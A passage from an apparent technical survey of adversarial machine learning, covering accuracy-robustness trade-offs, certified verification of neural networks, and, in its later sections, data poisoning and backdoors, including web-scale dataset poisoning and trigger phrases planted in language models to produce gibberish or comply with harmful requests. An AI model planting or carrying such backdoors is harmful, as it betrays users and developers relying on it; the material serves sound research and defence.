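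The need for more data depends on the kind of data. Handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network that rounds each pixel to black or white removes most small changes. Schmidt and colleagues showed that this rounding greatly reduces the number of examples needed. For CIFAR-10, the gains from unlabelled and generated pictures support their explanation. However, the record network trained on 300 million generated pictures, 6,000 times as many as the original training set, and still fell far short of human performance, so if lack of data is the main obstacle, the shortage is very large.

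### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Some of the difficulty might remain even with unlimited data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

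With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01. The sign of the average therefore gives the right label 99.87% of the time. An attacker who may change each feature by 0.06 can move the mean to −0.03y, which reduces the accuracy to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time even under this attack, because a change of 0.06 can't flip the sign of a feature whose value is 1 or −1.

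A mixture of the two doesn't avoid the conflict. In 5% of examples, x₁ is misleading and the weak features are right. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on at most 1% of all examples, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of these cases. But when an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose x₁ is right, the result looks exactly like one of these cases, so the classifier will be wrong at least four fifths of the time. Its robust accuracy therefore can't exceed 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. In general, if x₁ is right with probability p, a classifier with an ordinary error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). Linear feedback controllers have a similar trade-off.

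*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) points out that these attacked inputs don't meet its definition of adversarial examples. After the attack, the weak features favor the opposite label so strongly that an ideal observer who knew the distribution would choose it too. The classifier is wrong only relative to the label the example had before the attack. The invalid CIFAR-10 pictures raise the same issue, because the budget was large enough to change what people saw.

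Experiments on real images give some evidence of this conflict. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data was scarce, especially on handwritten digits, but reduced it when the whole dataset was available. The loss of accuracy has since shrunk, with the record network reaching 93.68% clean accuracy, though it also had far more data and computation than the 2017 network. The right comparison would be with an ordinary network given the same resources.

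*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because pictures of different classes are well separated in standard datasets. If pictures from different classes always differ by more than 2ε, a classifier can give each picture's label to everything within ε of it without contradiction, and so be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on those pictures. The classes in Tsipras's example overlap, so this argument doesn't apply there.

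This reply shows that a good classifier exists for the pictures in the dataset, which is weaker than showing that one can be learned. *A Closer Look* acknowledges that its results don't guarantee perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution, where close pairs may exist but be rare. Still, on datasets like CIFAR-10, the lost accuracy more likely comes from training methods and limited data than from a logical conflict between accuracy and robustness.

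### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that real pictures contain something like Tsipras's weak features. They defined a feature as a function f of the input, and called it useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive and robustly useful if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, including patterns that people can't see and an attacker can easily reverse.

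To test this, they made a small adversarial change to a picture of a dog, for example, so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the altered picture "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered pictures with correct labels. With randomly chosen target classes, the new network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

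In a stricter version, every class had a fixed target, so all dogs might be labelled "cats" and all cats "frogs". A network that relied on visible shapes would misclassify nearly every test picture. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it had learned from the tiny changes some patterns that also predict the true class in ordinary pictures. This result is hard to explain if adversarial examples are only accidents of a particular network. It also helps explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks would learn many of the same fragile patterns.

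The result doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't transfer between networks and that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested how useful the fragile features are outside ordinary supervised learning. According to the summary in *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), the features work poorly when a network learns without labels or transfers what it has learned to a new task. They may therefore be real patterns but specific to one kind of training.

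### High-dimensional geometry

Another theory attributes adversarial examples to the number of inputs. In many high-dimensional distributions, a smooth function is almost constant. If L is the function's Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which its output can change as the input moves, the distribution satisfies isoperimetry when

P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp( −dt² / 2cL² )

for some constant c. Let f(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, so that L = 1. If the classifier makes errors on a share μ of inputs, f is zero with probability μ, and the inequality then limits its average to √(2c ln(2/μ)/d). For normally distributed data scaled so that a typical input has length 1, c is 1. With 3,072 inputs and an error rate of 1%, the average distance to an error is at most 0.059, about 6% of the length of the input. Any classifier with that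 error rate would be vulnerable to changes of this size.

Real pictures vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) cites an estimate of about 40 effective dimensions for ImageNet. With d = 40, the limit on the distance is 0.51, about half the length of the input, so a classifier could be very robust. The effective number of dimensions could be higher if the data is tightly clustered.

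An experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is also evidence that geometry is not the whole explanation. They rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that a robust network uses. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way had good robust accuracy on the original test set. The number of dimensions and the test images had not changed, so neither can by itself have made the original network fragile.

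### Model size

Bubeck and Sellke used isoperimetry to show that robust networks have to be large. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n noisy training examples with d inputs each, more closely than the noise would allow a perfect rule to fit them. Then, leaving out constants and logarithms, its Lipschitz constant must be at least

L ≥ √(nd/p)

The proof bounds the probability that a function chosen in advance fits the data. A smooth function is nearly constant, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so it is unlikely that any of them fits unless p is at least nd/L². Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with about n to fit it at all.

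For MNIST's handwritten digits, Bubeck and Sellke estimate nd at 10⁶ to 10⁷, using an effective dimension of 15 to 150. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate is 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while robust networks at the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. Bubeck and Sellke call these comparisons highly speculative, partly because the theorem concerns the fit to training data, not accuracy on new images.

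The law's condition is necessary for robustness but doesn't guarantee it. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 150 million before any reduction for effective dimension. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters but misclassified 29% of attacked pictures, and a network with 79 million parameters did slightly better. The comparison is rough because generated pictures increase n, but it suggests that size was not the main obstacle for these networks. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) removes two of the law's original assumptions, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers networks with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the previous one.

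### Attacks outside the trained budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes the network trained on. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with an l-infinity budget of 0.3. It resisted smaller changes at least as well, but its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the budget passed 0.3. No network can resist a budget above 0.5, because the attacker can then turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

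A change measured by a different norm can also exceed the budget used in training, as the l2 attacks on Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier did. Even an l2 budget of 0.5, the standard on RobustBench, lets an attacker change a single input value by sixteen times the l-infinity limit of 8/255. This may partly explain the gap that Talluri reports between the average and worst-case robustness of leading models across several norms. Mądry and colleagues found that their digit network also resisted large l2 changes, but they tested this only with PGD, which can fail when gradients are obfuscated.

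Some harmless changes are large under all of these norms. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the pixel values along every sharp edge by far more than 8/255, though a person would hardly notice. Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set of changes to defend against depends on the application, so a developer who expects shifted or rotated pictures has to include them in the training attack.

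## Mathematical guarantees against small perturbations, from 2017

As published defences kept failing against new attacks, a growing number of researchers from 2017 tried to prove that no attack within the perturbation budget could succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that without such a proof, the failure of one attack usually doesn't rule out the success of another.

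Attacks give an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 pictures correctly. An attack fools it on 30 of these, and a proof guarantees that no allowed perturbation can fool it on 45 of the others. The true robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. A better attack or proof method can narrow this range by resolving some of the remaining 15 pictures.

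A certificate guarantees only that the prediction stays the same. Brau, Piras and colleagues note in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that a network can confidently misclassify a picture and have a certificate for the wrong answer. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the pictures that are both certified and correctly classified.

### Interval bounds for two neurons

The simplest proof method, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a small network whose two inputs are both 0, with an l-infinity budget of 1, so that an attacker can set each input anywhere from −1 to 1. Its two neurons compute

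h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

and the right class leads the other class by a margin of m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂. The prediction is correct as long as m is positive.

Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so each neuron's output lies between 0 and 2. The margin is therefore at least 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5, which doesn't rule out an error.

In fact no error is possible. The first neuron reaches 2 only if both inputs are 1, and the second only if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1. Their sum never exceeds 2, so the true minimum of the margin is 0.5. Interval bounds are looser because they treat the neurons as independent. In a deep network, each layer's intervals are computed from the previous layer's overestimates, so the bounds usually get looser with depth.

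### Linear relaxation and branch-and-bound

Linear relaxation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs, by enclosing the ReLU function between straight lines. If z lies between −2 and 2, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 2)/2, the line that joins the function's values at the two ends. This gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The input x₂ cancels out, and the guaranteed margin rises from −1.5 to −0.5. In general, if z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1, and some verifiers search for the values of α that give the tightest final bound.

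The bound is still negative, so the verifier splits the problem into cases, a method called branch-and-bound. Once it assumes that a neuron's input is positive or negative, the ReLU function is exactly linear and needs no relaxation:

- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- If x₁ + x₂ is positive, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂, but the relaxed bound on h₂ still allows a margin of −0.5. The verifier therefore splits this case again.
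- If x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- If both are positive, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5.

The margin is positive in every remaining case, which completes the proof. With enough time, branch-and-bound either proves that a ReLU network is robust at a given input or finds a counterexample, so it is called a complete method. However, the number of cases can double with every neuron whose sign is uncertain, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion cases. Brau and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Guy Katz and colleagues that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast on every network.

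### Training networks that are easier to certify

Developers can also train a network so that simple bounds work well on it. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found that interval bounds can be very weak on ordinary networks but become tight if the training loss is based on them.

Adversarial training uses the highest loss that an attack can find, which may be below the true worst-case loss, while certified training uses an upper bound, which may be well above it. In the example above, a perfect attack would find a margin of 0.5, and interval bounds would give −1.5. With the usual logarithmic loss, these margins correspond to losses of 0.47 and 1.70. A method called MTL-IBP trains on a weighted average of the two losses, which is 1.09 with equal weights.

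Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compared such methods after tuning them all with the same automated search. Many earlier results had come from poorly tuned settings, and recent progress was smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for large perturbation budgets. No method was best at every balance between clean and certified accuracy.

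A different approach limits the network's Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its scores can change. For l2 changes, the prediction can't change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (L√2)

If L is 1 and the two highest scores are 4 and 3, the radius is 0.71. Once L is known, the calculation uses only the scores, so the certificate takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. L is hard to determine, however. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024, which makes the certificate almost useless. Designers therefore usually restrict every layer to a constant of 1 and train the network to produce large differences between scores.

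*LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to networks with a billion parameters. It reports higher clean and certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks in nearly every comparison. The exception is CIFAR-10 at an l2 radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), where AOL, a 2022 network, has a certified accuracy of 49.0%.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

An annual competition tests verifiers on the same problems and comparable hardware. Each problem consists of a network, a claim about it and a time limit for proving the claim or finding a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 claims and finding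 counterexamples to 1,182.

The table gives its results on networks of different sizes:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
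| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16, full-size ImageNet pictures | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly since Katz and colleagues first studied the collision-avoidance networks. Some proofs then took days and others never finished, but three tools now solve each of the 186 problems within two minutes.

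A problem's difficulty depends on more than the network's size. VGG-16 has nearly 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved every VGG-16 problem. Some of these problems let the attacker change only one pixel, but others allow changes to the whole picture. The transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The developers of α,β-CROWN, who proposed the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, left out pictures that a basic linear relaxation could certify, so the share of unsolved problems on those benchmarks is higher than it would be on a random sample.

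A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. This result needs checking because ACT received penalties for ten answers on other benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark may not reveal when a tool wrongly reports a proof, since it excludes pictures with known adversarial examples.

The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

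### Randomised smoothing

In 2019 exact verifiers could handle only networks with up to about 100,000 activations, far too few for ImageNet. Cohen and colleagues avoided this limit with randomised smoothing, which treats the network as a black box and turns any classifier f into a new classifier g. To classify a picture x, g adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and returns the class that f is most likely to give. Two other groups had already proved that g's answer stays the same within some radius of x, and Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that can be guaranteed.

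Suppose there are two classes, and f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of a picture x as "cat". If an attacker adds δ to x, the cloud of noisy copies is centred on x + δ instead of x. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the share labelled "cat" can fall. It falls furthest if f labels as "cat" the points that are most common in the old cloud relative to the new one. These are the points furthest in the direction opposite to δ, so the worst possible f has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ.

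Along the direction of δ, the noise is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. For the "cat" side to contain a share p_A of the old cloud, the boundary must be at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The attack moves the picture towards the boundary by ‖δ‖, which lowers the share of "cat" answers to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two classes, the attacker could also raise the share of the runner-up, p_B. The same argument applied to both classes gives the radius

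R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. No change to the input with an l2 norm below 0.64 can alter g's answer. If we know only these two probabilities about f, we can't guarantee a larger radius, because for any larger change there is some f with the same probabilities for which g's answer would change.

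Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on noisy ImageNet pictures and certified a sample of 500 test pictures:

| l2 radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Best noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 57% | 37% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 57% | 19% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 44% | 12% | 1 |

At the time, smoothing was the only kind of certified defence that worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. Researchers have since adapted it to poisoned training data and to agents that receive falsified observations.

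### The costs of smoothing

The exact probabilities are unknown, so the certifier has to estimate them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most likely class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture, and each certificate still had up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, p_A is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 3.8σ. With 1,000 copies it would be 2.5σ, so a hundred times as much computation makes the radius only about 50% larger.

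A prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but g gave no answer for 12% of ordinary pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can push the vote close to a tie with a change within the certified radius, so that g often gives no answer.

More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image. In the table, clean accuracy drops from 67% to 44% as σ rises from 0.25 to 1. Diffusion models, a type of image generator, can help. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a comparison on ImageNet in which they achieved the highest certified accuracy. The paper's own method scored lower but ran 9 to 12 times faster.

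Smoothing with normal noise protects poorly against l-infinity attacks, which can change every pixel at once. In a picture made of d numbers, an l2 radius of R covers l-infinity changes of only up to R/√d. For a full-size ImageNet picture, √d is 388, so a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 0.0013 per number, a third of one brightness level. Covering changes of 8/255 would need a radius of 12.2. With 100,000 samples, certifying that radius requires noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the full range from black to white.

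Higher resolution allows more noise. Averaging each block of four by four pixels turns a 224 by 224 picture into a 56 by 56 one and divides the noise by four, so the larger picture can tolerate four times as much. The l2 radius then grows as fast as √d, and the l-infinity budget stays about the same instead of shrinking. But on ImageNet, accuracy is already low at a σ of 1.

### Certified and empirical accuracy on CIFAR-10

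The certified networks in the 2026 competition can be compared with the record network of Bartoldson and colleagues, since both use CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | Not reported |
| Certified training, 2026 | 57.19% | Not reported | 35.49% |

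The best certified accuracy may be somewhat higher than 35.49%. Ladner and colleagues include this network among the state of the art, but *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes Lipschitz methods as clearly the best at this perturbation size.

Weak proofs explain little of the gap in robust accuracy between the certified network and the record network. Given 1,000 seconds per picture, α,β-CROWN left only 1.34% of the test pictures undecided, so the certified network's true robust accuracy is at most 36.83%, much lower than the record network's appears to be. Certified training makes the proofs possible but seems to lower accuracy a great deal, although part of the gap may come from the record network having far more training data than the original CIFAR-10 set.

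The proofs can be a bigger obstacle at smaller budgets. A wider network trained for a budget of 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 60.28%, with another 14.33% of pictures undecided.

### Rounding errors and realistic attacks

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first and 1 if it subtracts first. If a verifier proves that the right class leads by a tiny margin, rounding in the deployed network could still make it choose another class.

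Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. In 2026 the organisers ran each counterexample in one fixed version of the software and applied the input limits exactly. If the network's output missed the conditions by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received points, but its counterexample could not refute another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software used.

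Verifiers can also contain ordinary bugs. One benchmark includes adversarial examples designed to be hard for PGD to find, so that a failed attack can't be taken as proof that a network is robust. On its 60 problems, α,β-CROWN received one penalty and NeuralSAT, another leading tool, received eight. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

Even a correct proof covers only the changes in the threat model, and a real attacker may be able to make others. Some benchmarks are meant to represent more realistic changes. One tests whether tools can certify classifiers against small camera movements. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Another uses a neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. Several tools solved all 72 of its problems,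 but the guarantee covers only the distortions that the network can generate.

The sentence benchmark represents each sentence as a list of 30 numbers and draws a box around the numbers for a sentence and its paraphrases. The box can contain points that match no real sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be impossible to write. The box can also leave out paraphrases the developers didn't think of, which an attacker could use against a classifier with a valid certificate.

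## Poisoned training data and backdoors in large models, from 2017

The poisoning attacks of 2012 targeted victims who collected their own data and trained their own models. By 2017 training a large neural network could take weeks on many processors, so many developers paid a cloud company to do it or adapted a network that someone else had published. They also trained on huge collections of web pages and pictures that nobody had checked. An attacker could now control the training or poison the data by posting malicious examples online.

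### How a backdoor forms

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) studies a dishonest company that trains a network for a customer. The customer chooses the network's design and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on held-out examples. The company copies some of the training pictures, adds a trigger such as a small yellow square to the copies, gives them a wrong label, and trains the network on the originals and the copies together.

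Suppose the network gives a stop sign a score of 5 for "stop" and 1 for "speed limit". The poisoned copies are labeled "speed limit" and differ from ordinary stop signs only in the yellow square. To fit both groups, training has to make the square add more than 4 to the "speed limit" score. Pictures without the square keep their old scores, so the network passes the customer's test.

The backdoored network for handwritten digits misclassified 0.48% of clean pictures, compared with 0.50% for one without a backdoor, and gave more than 99% of triggered pictures the attacker's label. Backdoored networks trained on American traffic signs classified 90% to 94% of stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs. One did the same with a photograph of a real stop sign that had a yellow Post-it note on it. Gu and colleagues also found groups of neurons in these networks that responded only when the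 trigger was present.

The backdoor partly survived when a user adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining its final layers. On pictures with the trigger, the adapted network was 61.6% accurate, compared with 70.2% for one adapted from a network without the backdoor. When the attacker first multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 10, accuracy fell to 49.7% on pictures with the trigger but was 71.3% on clean pictures, close to the 72.7% achieved without the backdoor. Researchers later planted backdoors in agents too.

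### Correctly labelled poison

*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that uses correctly labelled poison images. A person checking the training set is less likely to notice these than a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The attack makes the network misclassify one particular picture without altering that picture.

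Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a picture t of an airplane as a frog. He starts with a picture b of a frog and looks for a new picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features that the network's last hidden layer computes. The second term keeps x looking like the frog, so a person labels it "frog". The first term gives x nearly the same features as the airplane, which is called a feature collision. When the network trains on x, it has to move its decision boundary so that these features count as a frog, and the airplane usually ends up on the same side.

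This attack works very well if the victim keeps an existing network fixed and trains only the last layer. In a test with dogs and fish, a single poisoned picture among about 1,800 training examples succeeded in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy dropped by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. Shafahi and colleagues point out that the task was unusually easy to attack. The last layer had 2,048 weights, more than there were training examples, so it could fit every example exactly.

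If the victim retrains every layer, training can change the early layers so that the poisoned frog gets frog-like features again, and the decision boundary hardly moves. To overcome this, Shafahi and colleagues blended a faint copy of the target into each of about 50 poisoned pictures. This attack succeeded up to 60% of the time.

Those networks still started from trained weights. A network that starts from random weights is harder to poison because its features change throughout training. In principle the attacker could solve the same two-level optimisation problem as for support vector machines, but this would require differentiating through the whole training run. An approximate method, MetaPoison, needed as much computation as nearly 9,000 passes through the training data.

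Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, reduced this to roughly one pass with gradient matching. The attacker would like the victim to train on the target picture with the wrong label. Since he can't add that example, he alters correctly labelled pictures so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient the mislabelled target would have produced. He minimises

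1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

where g is the gradient for the mislabelled target and h is the sum of the gradients for the poisoned pictures. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. If a model has two parameters, with g = (3, 4) and h = (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. A small training step against h then lowers the attacker's loss by 96% as much as an equally long step against g.

The attacker calculates these gradients on one network he has trained and relies on the match also holding for the victim's network. Geiping and colleagues altered 0.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, changing no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255, and compromised a network trained from scratch on the altered dataset. They assumed that the attacker knew the victim's network design but not its starting weights.

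### How far success depended on the test

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, compared poisoning attacks under the same conditions. They first reproduced the original experiments for four attacks. Besides feature collision, these were:

- convex polytope, which surrounds the target with several poisoned pictures in feature space;
- clean-label backdoor, which makes pictures hard to recognise so that the network relies on a trigger patch;
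- hidden-trigger backdoor, which gives ordinary-looking pictures the features of pictures with a patch.

They then set common rules. Every poisoned picture had to stay within 8/255 of the original, the targets were chosen at random, and training included standard steps such as random cropping. When a model was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker could poison 500 of the 50,000 pictures.

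| Attack | Success in the original setting | Last layer retrained, attacker knows the network | Last layer retrained, attacker doesn't know it | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Gradient matching | Not reproduced | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

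Small changes to the original experiments made the attacks much less effective. Using a standard optimiser with random flips and crops cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%, and of convex polytope from 88% to 19%. Just mirroring the target picture cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so an attacker who wants a system to overlook a physical object would often fail, because the object can appear at any angle. Some of the original "correctly labelled" pictures were also too distorted for a person to recognise.

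The rules exclude mislabelled pictures with visible triggers, so the results have little bearing on the backdoors of Gu and colleagues. Gradient matching also remained a threat, with a success rate of 26% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on a larger set of pictures.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also questioned the usual practice of measuring an attacker's budget as a percentage of the training data. When they kept the percentage at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, success rates changed a great deal, with no consistent trend.

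### Poisoning datasets scraped from the web

Most of this research assumed that an attacker could get poisoned data into the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. If a website's domain name expires, an attacker can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

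An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M (about 40,000 of 400 million) or in COYO-700M for $60 a year. Researchers studying ten datasets bought some expired domains, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets that they could have poisoned.

They then tested the effect on a private copy of LAION-400M. Because an attacker couldn't change the captions, they replaced only pictures that already had suitable captions. After 1,000 replacements, or 0.00025% of the dataset, a model trained on it gave a chosen picture the attacker's label 60% of the time. The same number of replacements made a filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

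Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. Many language models train on copies that Wikipedia makes of its articles on the 1st and 20th of each month. The copying process goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article just before it is copied. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but the false text stays in the copy.

Carlini and colleagues recommended copying articles in random order, or delaying new edits until moderators have time to revert bad ones. For picture datasets, they recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, but three datasets released later did not provide hashes. Checking hashes also rejects pictures with harmless changes, such as resizing. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed noticeably since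 the dataset's release, so a strict check would have discarded at least 45% of it.

The researchers looked for signs that someone had already bought domains to poison two of these datasets and found none.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Earlier studies of language models assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that is about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below. Larger models train on more text, so they seemed harder to poison.

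Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

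The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every model poisoned with at least 250 documents.

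This doesn't contradict the limit Kearns and Li proved, which depends on the share of corrupted examples. Their adversary has to cancel out genuine evidence about ordinary inputs. If a trigger never appears in genuine text, more genuine text gives the model no direct evidence against the backdoor. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution of the poisoned examples.

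They found the same pattern with other behaviours. In one experiment, a trigger made a partly trained model switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open chatbot model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The main experiment does not show that 250 web pages can make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that can be measured without further training, and more complicated behaviour might need more documents. Developers also train chatbots further to be helpful and refuse harmful requests, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted beforehand would survive that training. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.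 The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

### Filtering the data and reconstructing triggers

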